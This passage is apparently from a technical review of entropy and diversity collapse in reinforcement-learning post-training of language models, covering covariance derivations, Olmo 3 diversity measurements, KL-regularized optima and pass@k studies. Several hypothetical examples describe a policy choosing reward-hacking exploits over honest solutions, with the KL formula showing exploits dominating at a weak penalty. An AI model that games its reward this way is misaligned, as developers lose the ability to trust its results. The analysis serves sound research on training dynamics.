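| Failures | Actions 1 and 2 | Entropy in nats | Change in entropy per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.0% and 4.0% | 0.39 | +0.035 |
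| 50% | 34.6% and 15.4% | 1.00 | +0.052 |
| 10% | 73.5% and 16.5% | 0.75 | −0.035 |
| 1% | 91.5% and 7.5% | 0.32 | −0.002 |

Entropy rises at first because the most likely action fails and so has a negative advantage. It falls once the most likely action succeeds.

The language models' entropy fell without the initial rise seen in the toy model. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance in a run with Qwen2.5-7B and found that it was positive throughout, largest in the early steps, and larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. The difference from the toy model is likely because the toy model treats all failures as one action. A language model's failures can be spread over many wrong answers, so a correct answer may be its most likely output even on a problem it usually gets wrong.

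The measured covariance and drop in entropy followed very similar curves, which supports the derivation. However, the derivation uses an approximation for small steps and treats each action's logit as an independent parameter, whereas a language model's outputs share weights.

At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens. The half of the tokens with the highest values averaged 0.152 and contributed 0.076 to the overall mean, so the other half contributed about −0.073. The downward pull on entropy is therefore the small difference between two much larger opposing contributions. The top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.1 and contributed about 0.006, twice the overall mean. That would explain how Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two remedies that restrain only a tiny share of high-covariance tokens, can change the whole entropy curve.

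Later theory makes the meaning of "rare" more exact. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, begin with an update to a single logit and extend the result to GRPO. If only action $k$'s logit changes, the covariance formula reduces to

$$\Delta H \approx -\pi_k(\ln \pi_k + H)\,\delta_k$$

Raising a token's logit lowers entropy exactly when its probability $\pi_k$ is greater than $e^{-H}$, which is one divided by the effective number of choices. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold is about 0.36, so reinforcing the first token lowers entropy and reinforcing either of the others raises it. If entropy at some position has fallen to 0.05 nats, the threshold is about 0.95, and reinforcing any token except the dominant one raises entropy again. A fall in entropy can therefore reverse, provided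 the policy still samples another token and that token earns reward.

Entropy can also fall when every response gets the same reward. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyzed a policy that trains on its own samples and gets a reward of 1 for each one. On average, such an update leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, but sampling noise can still lower the entropy. If noise moves an even choice between two answers to 60–40 or 40–60 with equal chance, the average probability of each answer stays at 50%, while entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. Huang and colleagues proved that expected entropy falls this way, under a condition on the entropy's curvature, even if every response gets a reward of −1. In the three-action model, the same kind of noise pushed runs from an even start toward one successful action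 or the other. A declining entropy curve may therefore reflect chance as well as selection.

### Whether lost entropy causes the plateau

A policy with zero entropy always gives the same response to a prompt, and that response can be right or wrong. So entropy alone cannot determine accuracy, and the ceiling of $b - a$ holds only for runs that follow the fitted curve. Cui and colleagues don't consider the law universal, and note that other teams saw different entropy patterns with other models or with training data that the policy had not generated itself. They attribute the ceiling to narrowed outputs, not to a limit built into RL.

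The close fit is weak evidence of causation. If accuracy and entropy both approach their final values at the same exponential rate, simply because the same updates move both, then accuracy is an exact linear function of entropy, and over a small range it is nearly linear in $e^H$ as well. Many of the more than 200 points on such a curve would be successive measurements from the same run, so they would be weaker evidence than their number suggests.

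Interventions are more informative, and Cui and colleagues tried several. When they added an entropy bonus to the training objective, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy stayed stable, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs. A KL penalty toward the reference model also stabilized entropy but reduced accuracy. If the loss of entropy alone had caused the plateau, keeping entropy up should have helped. KL-Cov did raise entropy and accuracy together, but this does not support the law, because on a fixed curve with positive $a$ higher entropy goes with lower accuracy. Across the settings of their own methods, Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between entropy level and performance.

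Entropy and accuracy can also fall together, the opposite of what the fitted law would predict. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models that went through different amounts of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. In a model fine-tuned for one pass through the data, token entropy fell from 0.078 to 0.049 nats between GRPO steps 10 and 400. In a model fine-tuned for 5.8 passes, it fell from 0.018 to 0.004. The second model's groups of eight rollouts became nearly identical, and its chance of solving a problem in one attempt dropped from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200.

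*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), by contrast, found that entropy made no detectable difference to final performance. One model began GRPO with high entropy after distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student's own outputs token by token. Two others began with low entropy after supervised fine-tuning. The distilled model's entropy stayed higher during RL, but its pass@16 on geometry problems ended at 73.4%, compared with 72.4% and 73.5% for the others. The confidence intervals for the differences all included zero.

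These results are compatible if entropy matters mainly when it is close to zero. At that point, the rollouts in a group become copies of one another, and GRPO has nothing to compare. Above that level, additional entropy may be useful variety or just noise. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) supports this reading. In its runs at two model sizes, the ranking by performance did not match the ranking by entropy. It analyzes entropy separately for rewarded and unrewarded outputs, since variety among correct solutions is more useful than variety among mistakes. How entropy changes over time may also matter. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) trained models on only a few examples and found that several methods kept entropy at moderate levels but still scored well below one that also controlled this change.

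Entropy is still worth monitoring during training. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) links high entropy to self-checking, error correction and rare solutions. This is a correlation, so it does not show that raising entropy would produce more of them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links severe entropy collapse to poor calibration, meaning that the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

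### Agents whose entropy rises again

The steep fall and plateau were observed in models that answer in a single turn. Entropy can change quite differently in agents, which act over many steps and use tools. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents with GRPO and a related algorithm, GIGPO, on household tasks in a text-based world and on purchases in a simulated online store. Entropy fell at first, then repeatedly rose sharply and subsided throughout training.

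The first fall has a mundane cause. The model learns the required format for its actions, and the share of valid actions quickly saturates. What follows depends on the shared weights that the derivation with separate logits leaves out. Inside the network, successful and failed trajectories look much alike, so an update that makes a failure less likely can do the same to a success. Take one correct rollout with an advantage of +1 and one wrong rollout with an advantage of −1, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. The correct rollout's log-probability then changes in proportion to

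$$\lVert g_1\rVert^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2$$

The first term is the effect of reinforcing the correct rollout, and the second is the spillover from penalizing the wrong one. If the first is 2 and the second is 2.5, the correct rollout becomes less likely even though it earned the reward.

Valid trajectories are the most likely ones at this stage, so when their log-probabilities fall, the covariance turns negative and entropy rises, as the formula predicts. The flatter policy then samples more varied trajectories, which interfere with one another less. The probabilities of correct trajectories recover, and the policy concentrates on them. Their growing similarity then leads to the next eruption.

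In these runs, the output mostly got worse when entropy rose. Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 trajectories at successive checkpoints and found more repeated sentences and more invented product attributes during entropy eruptions. These behaviors could persist after entropy fell and accumulate over later cycles. A rise in entropy also does not guarantee that lost good behaviors have returned.

### Reasoning that stops depending on the prompt

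In *RAGEN-2* (2026), Wang, Gui and colleagues found that reasoning can lose variety while entropy stays the same. Their agents' reasoning still varied from sample to sample, but it used the same set of templates whatever the prompt. They call this template collapse.

Let $X$ be the prompt and $Z$ the reasoning. The total variety of reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = H(Z \mid X) + I(X;Z)$$

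The first part is variety among responses to the same prompt, which entropy logs measure. The second is mutual information, which measures how well the prompt can be identified from the reasoning. For example, a model might have four ways of reasoning and face two prompts. If it uses two of them equally often on one prompt and the other two equally often on the other, each part equals $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If it then starts using the same two on both prompts, it has lost the other two, and mutual information falls to zero. The first part is still 0.69 nats, so the entropy log doesn't show the loss.

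Mutual information is hard to compute for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They take a piece of reasoning, compute how likely it would be under each prompt in a batch, and check whether the true prompt gives the highest likelihood. With 64 prompts, guessing succeeds 1.56% of the time, so a score near that level means the reasoning no longer depends on the prompt. Across several kinds of tasks, mutual information correlated with final performance much more strongly than entropy did.

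*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to weak reward signals. When rewards vary little across responses to the same prompt, the task gradient is small, and regularization terms such as the KL penalty dominate the update. These terms contain no information about how to solve a particular task, so they gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different prompts.

### Which behaviors an entropy curve can reveal

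Averaging entropy over tokens can also make it hard to track a particular behavior. A policy might choose between an honest solution and an exploit at a single token, with even odds, and write the rest of a 1,000-token response almost deterministically. That choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats but adds only about 0.0007 nats to the per-token average. The logged average would be close to zero even though each strategy appeared in half of all rollouts. Conversely, average entropy could fall by half because the model's wording became more uniform, with no change in its strategies.

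The entropy curve also doesn't show which successful behavior is becoming dominant. In the three-action model, the entropy and reward curves are the same whichever successful action starts with the higher probability. Even the stage of training is hard to infer from entropy, which is 0.39 nats when the model fails 90% of the time and 0.32 nats when it fails 1% of the time.

Very low entropy is still a useful warning, because a developer can respond by checking whether the rollouts in a group differ. If the rollouts have become copies of each other, the alternatives are suppressed, but the developer cannot tell from an entropy log whether they are also unreachable or erased. To learn which behaviors remain, the developer has to sample many answers to a fixed set of prompts at successive checkpoints and count the different approaches.

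## Where the Olmo 3 models lose diversity

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this kind of sampling with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. In the two model lines that went through every stage, the stages before RL removed 61% and 66% of the base model's diversity on the main measure, and RL then changed it by no more than 5 percentage points.

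### Three training lines from one base model

The study covers the base model and three lines of models trained from it, 13 models in all, each with 7 billion parameters. Two of the lines went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RL. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

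- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The RL stage used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty.
- The Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
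- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL, with different rewards or training lengths.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, math, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the reasoning traces first, so the results describe final answers only. For the main measure, a network turns each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and diversity is one minus the average similarity between pairs:

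$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Identical answers score zero. If 16 answers split evenly between two unrelated meanings, 64 of the 120 pairs differ and $D$ is 0.53. A second measure, the Vendi score, converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, which is 2 in this example. The other two measures are based on the variety of word sequences and on whether the answers contradict one another.

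### The loss at each stage

The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

$D$ fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of answers among 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

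The 38-point loss in the Instruct row is relative to the base model, but Instruct fine-tuning began from a Think model that had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. This second round of fine-tuning therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62%. On the median task, it recovered 40% of the diversity that the first round had removed.

So the first collapse was partly reversible, but reversing it took about two million training examples. This doesn't show that the old answers came back, because the new data may have taught the model different ones. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) recovered variety more directly, by replacing selected layers of the post-trained network with those from the pre-trained one. Because this method restores old weights, it can't show whether the post-trained weights had kept the lost answers.

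RL reduced diversity in the Instruct line but raised it slightly on most tasks in the Think line. The Instruct loss comes largely from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where RL cut $D$ from 0.141 to 0.078. Without GSM8K, the average loss from RL would be about 2 points. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that diversity in the Think line had already reached its minimum, and that RL without a KL penalty could recover some suppressed answers. Each line is a single training run, though, so a shift of 4 points is only weak evidence of an effect.

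The 93% for RL-Zero does not show that RL is harmless to diversity, because most of these models had not learned much. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. The clearest exception is a code-trained model with a longer RL run, which raised accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval from at most 18% to 66%. Taken together, its answers there were slightly more varied than the base model's ($D$ of 0.44 against 0.41), but its correct answers were less varied (0.07 against 0.12). This is weak evidence of narrowing, because the base model had few correct programs to compare and a measure of program structure found almost no difference.

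Other work also finds that models lose diversity early in post-training. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, pass@k fell quickly during supervised fine-tuning while single-attempt accuracy improved, and later RL did not restore pass@k. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that fine-tuning narrows larger models more, so results from a 7-billion-parameter model may understate the narrowing in larger ones.

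### Data, method and answer format

The Think and Instruct lines used the same three methods but lost their diversity at different stages, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The Think model imitated a narrow set of examples from two related teachers, which left little diversity for DPO to remove, while the Instruct model still had more to lose at that stage. Because both lines ended at similar levels, the researchers conclude that data composition affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level.

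The study recommends using more teachers, but no run varied only the number of teachers. The two fine-tuning sets also differed in their subjects and in whether they included reasoning, and the two lines started from different models. The study establishes that the location of the collapse varies with the data, as its abstract says, but an experiment is still needed to test whether the data causes that variation.

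To test the role of answer format, the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block. On GSM8K, $D$ barely changed (0.051 to 0.052), although accuracy dropped by 18 points. Diversity fell on the two program-writing benchmarks. No task recovered its diversity, and the researchers concluded that the collapse is in the models' weights.

The claim about weights is well supported for math and code, but the paper's own summarization results make it doubtful for summaries. When the final Think model skipped its reasoning, diversity on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added variety was probably bad writing.

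Skipping the reasoning also tests only one part of the format. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates, the fixed markers that show who is speaking, make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even when sampling is highly random.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer solutions

A model also loses diversity when it stops making varied mistakes, and that loss is harmless. To separate it from a narrowing of correct solutions, Karouzos and colleagues computed $D$ again for correct answers only. On GSM8K, the base model scored 0.172 for all answers and 0.135 for correct ones, and the final Think model scored 0.051 and 0.050. Diversity thus fell by 0.121 overall and by 0.085 among correct answers, so about 70% of the drop was a narrowing of correct solutions. The paper's summary figures for this share are a little lower for math, at 57% to 64%, and range from under 10%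 on HumanEval to 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. The HumanEval figure is low because most of the base model's programs failed, so most of its diversity came from incorrect programs.

Stories and questions about values have no correct answer to filter by. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6, yet a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think line lost 78% of its diversity. These measures show only how spread out the answers are, not which viewpoints disappeared.

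### When the best policy is a narrow one

Researchers had been reporting collapse in preference-trained models for several years. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argued that the standard RL objective is wrong for language models because maximizing reward alone leads to a collapsed distribution. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI described as infamous the observation that ChatGPT seemed to know only a handful of jokes. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) measured how each step of a typical preference-training pipeline changed diversity. A 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which the Olmo paper cites, found that RL from human feedback left less variety than supervised fine-tuning did.

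These reports left open whether training had gone wrong or had done what the objective rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out which policy would result if training solved the problem perfectly. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the usual objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

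Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\ln Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. For two answers $a$ and $b$ it implies

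$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}$$

If two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If their rewards differ by 0.1, the ratio changes by a factor of about 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$, about 148 at $\beta = 0.02$, and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.001$, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common.

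Take the reference model from the three-action example, with two successful actions at 6% and 4% and failures, worth nothing, at 90%. The optimal shares of actions 1 and 2 are then:

| Rewards of actions 1 and 2 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 80% and 20% | 99.6% and 0.4% |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 36% and 64% | 1% and 99% |

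With a weak penalty, even a small difference in reward makes the best policy nearly deterministic. This matters most when a reward model scores the answers, because its scores almost always differ slightly, even between answers a person would call equally good.

A strong KL penalty can also keep a common behavior more likely than a rarer one that earns more reward. In the earlier example, honest solutions earn 0.8 and start at 9%, while exploits earn 1.0 and start at 1%. If training maximizes reward alone, exploits always end up replacing honest solutions. With a KL penalty, honest solutions remain more likely than exploits at the optimum as long as $\beta$ is above $0.2/\ln 9$, or about 0.09. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces about 55% honest solutions and 45% exploits. At $\beta = 0.02$, it produces more than 99.9% exploits. This effect also depends on keeping the reference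 model fixed. If a developer repeatedly trains to the optimum and uses the result as the new reference, five rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ produce the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.02$.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from the same formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can produce keeps a positive probability at the optimum. The probability does stay above zero, but an answer whose odds have fallen by a factor of $10^{43}$ will not appear in any run.

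The formula explains less about Olmo 3 than the title of the GX-Chen paper might suggest. Supervised fine-tuning, where the Think line lost most of its diversity, uses no reward, and the RL stage had no KL penalty. The formula applies only to the DPO stage, since DPO is derived from it. In other models, diversity lost during fine-tuning still affects RL, because developers usually use the fine-tuned model as the reference for the KL penalty. If fine-tuning has made one solution a hundred times as likely as another, and both earn full reward, perfectly optimized RL with a KL penalty will preserve that ratio.

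### Narrowing that comes from sampling

When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy preserves the reference model's variety among them, but training can still lose it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave full reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. The runs that settled on 2 did not reach the optimum, because the formula rules out a policy that prefers 2.

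Without a KL penalty, there is no unique optimum. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that the objective is then just the total probability of correct answers, which is 100% both for a policy that always gives the same correct answer and for one that gives a thousand correct answers equally often. Which policy results depends on the path of training. When all correct answers started out equally likely in their toy model, one gained a lead by chance and the updates then widened it, as in the three-action model.

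An answer with a probability of 0.1% still appears in about eight of every thousand groups of eight samples, so in most training runs it is suppressed but not necessarily unreachable. Lochab and colleagues call the end of this process irreversible because a rare answer hardly ever appears in a group, but that is too strong for most runs.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the sampling noise to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations. The noise is proportional to the learning rate and shrinks with the square root of the group size, so making groups four times as large halves it. But a larger group can sometimes be worse for rare answers. *F-GRPO* (2026) examines groups that produce an update but contain no example of a rare correct solution, since these updates can move probability away from it. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and 1% use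 a rare correct method. The chance of such a group is about 49% with two attempts per group, 92% with eight, 72% with 32 and 28% with 128. The chance is lower for very small groups because they often produce no update, and for very large groups because they usually include the rare method.

The two kinds of collapse need different remedies. If the optimum itself is narrow, larger groups and smaller steps only bring the policy closer to it, so the developer has to change the rewards, the reference model or $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold are equally likely at the optimum. In the integer task, many runs with this change produced 1 and 2 about equally often. If the collapse comes from sampling, larger groups and smaller steps reduce the random part of it, but an existing lead still grows on average. Lochab and colleagues therefore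 add a penalty for uneven use of correct answers, which pushes the policy to close the gap.

### Different words, the same story

Whether a remedy appears to work depends on what the developer measures. On story prompts, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 in the Olmo base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied. Comparing only the text of programs can mislead in the same way, since programs that share few lines can all rely on the same exploit.

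Methods designed to preserve diversity have the same weakness. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on preference pairs chosen for both diversity and quality, but its story-writing test computed every diversity metric on the first five words. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that two deeper features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening, collapsed even in models trained with diversity-preserving methods. It tentatively attributes this to training amplifying implicit preferences in the reward signal. That would fit the formula for the optimum. If one kind of arc consistently scores slightly higher, a weak penalty lets it dominate, however much the wording varies.

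*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracks story structure through the training stages of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The researchers gave each checkpoint the beginning of a human story and measured how unevenly the continuation moved from topic to topic. Human writers tend to dwell on a subject and then jump. For stories from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness was already 8% below the human level in the base model, before post-training. It was 15% below after supervised fine-tuning and fell further by the end of RL. The prompt format also changed between the base model and the fine-tuned one, so the 7-point difference between them is not purely an effect of training. Over the stages, the continuations also came to contain less surprise and conflict and more neutral sentences. By the final stage, the differences in style between continuations of magazine, workshop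 and amateur stories were more than 90% smaller than those between the human originals.

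## Whether trained models lose solutions the base model could find

Giving less varied answers doesn't hurt a model on a math problem as long as one correct method survives, but it can lose solutions if training makes the only working method for some problems rare. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) reported evidence of such a loss. The RL-trained models beat the base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both could try hundreds of times.

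### How pass@k curves can cross

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2% before training. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. The last column of the table covers the case where the trained model still solves the second problem in 0.1% of attempts.

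| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training | After, with 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% | 48% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% | 56% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 50% | 82% |

Training triples pass@1 but nearly halves pass@128, and the base model does better from seven attempts onward. With 128 attempts, a success rate of 0.1% is hard to distinguish from zero without a much larger sample. A drop in pass@k therefore shows that some solutions became rarer, but not that they disappeared.

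In practice, researchers draw $n$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two of 256 samples are correct, pass@128 is about 75%. Yue and colleagues set $n$, the number of samples per problem, equal to the largest $k$ on each curve, so at the end of a curve that reaches $k = 1{,}024$, a problem counts as solved if just one of the 1,024 samples is correct.

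### The evidence from 2025

Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that another team had trained on math problems using GRPO. They tested the models on six math benchmarks with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 samples. Tests on programming and on math problems with images showed the same pattern.

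The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself, on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and kept 821 others for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
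| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems, with almost no drop in pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose by only 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4. By the end, the model solved about 43 fewer test problems within 256 attempts than the base model. The choice of algorithm made little difference, though three of the six algorithms compared in the paper (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the test problems.

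For some benchmarks, the paper lists which problems each model solved. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a slice of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the trained model lost four problems and gained one. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all be losses one time in 16, so counts this small are weak evidence by themselves. The same pattern across model families and tasks is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues also found that more questions lost a verified success after training than gained one.

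A user can't simply undo the loss by sampling more randomly. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They also argue that the trained models' solutions were already in the base models. On the only two problems they checked, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested the same idea on 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right after RL but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples, so on these problems RL made existing solutions more likely.

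In the terms used for lock-in, the missing solutions are suppressed at the stated number of samples. Yue and colleagues did not try to restore them with different data or further training, so their results don't show that the solutions were unreachable or erased. The findings apply to models of up to 32 billion parameters and the training recipes of early 2025. Yue and colleagues call for longer training and better exploration.

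### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A high pass@1024 could therefore reflect guessing more than reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct.

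They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and an RL-trained version of it. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks. There was none on Minerva, perhaps because the RL data contained only math problems with whole-number answers.

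Wen and colleagues graded each solution several times with an 8-billion-parameter language model and checked some of its judgments by hand, but the model can still make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had already read solutions themselves to check for lucky guesses. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a random program almost never passes a set of tests. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores on AIME, but it doesn't account for the whole pattern.

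Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a problem use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%. The average reward is then 0.26, and in a large group the average advantage is about +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. GRPO therefore reinforces correct reasoning even though it scores only answers. The argument covers only the total share of correct reasoning, which could rise even as the variety of correct methods falls. It also assumes that groups contain both successes and failures, which is rare when the success rate is 0.2%.

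### Which learned format wins

The Qwen developers have not disclosed all of their pre-training data, so it is hard to know which solutions their base models had learned. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pre-training their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of data. Three of the datasets contained solutions to similar math problems in recognizably different formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 each used a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. They then trained the models on GSM8K with RL and counted how often each format appeared.

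A small model pre-trained on all three switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the RL problems, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end. The other mixtures also converged on a single format, but which one won was harder to predict:

- In most runs with the small model, the format that was most accurate before RL won, even from behind. One model started with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and ended with TinyGSM's.
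- When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in that model's pre-training data, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate. This time OpenMathInstruct1's format won, and overall accuracy fell.
- In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary language won, although it started as the rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM's.

The first outcome fits the three-action model, in which a difference in reward can overcome an early lead. The third doesn't fit, because with fixed rewards, an action that is both rarer and less rewarded than a rival can never overtake it. But a format's accuracy can change during training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language. If RL improved that skill faster than the others, the starting accuracies would have been a poor predictor of which format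 became dominant.

Using a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001 preserved some variety. The small model kept some answers in ordinary language, reached about the same pass@1, and had a stable pass@64. But when Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to their own GRPO run, pass@128 was much lower than without it, while pass@1 was about the same.

*Echo Chamber* shows that RL can suppress whole formats, but it does not test whether changing the reward would bring them back. Losing a format also isn't the same as losing the ability to solve a problem. On AIME problems, which were not in the RL data, the 1-billion-parameter models' pass@64 improved after RL.

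### Choosing a strategy and improving one

A model can also keep several strategies if each one works best on a different kind of problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Half the problems gave a starting value and a list of operations and asked for the result. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting value.

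The team used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reason forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way at random. Forward reasoning suits the first kind of problem and backward reasoning the second. The fine-tuning problems had two to five steps, and the table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine.

| Strategies taught | After fine-tuning | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
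|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

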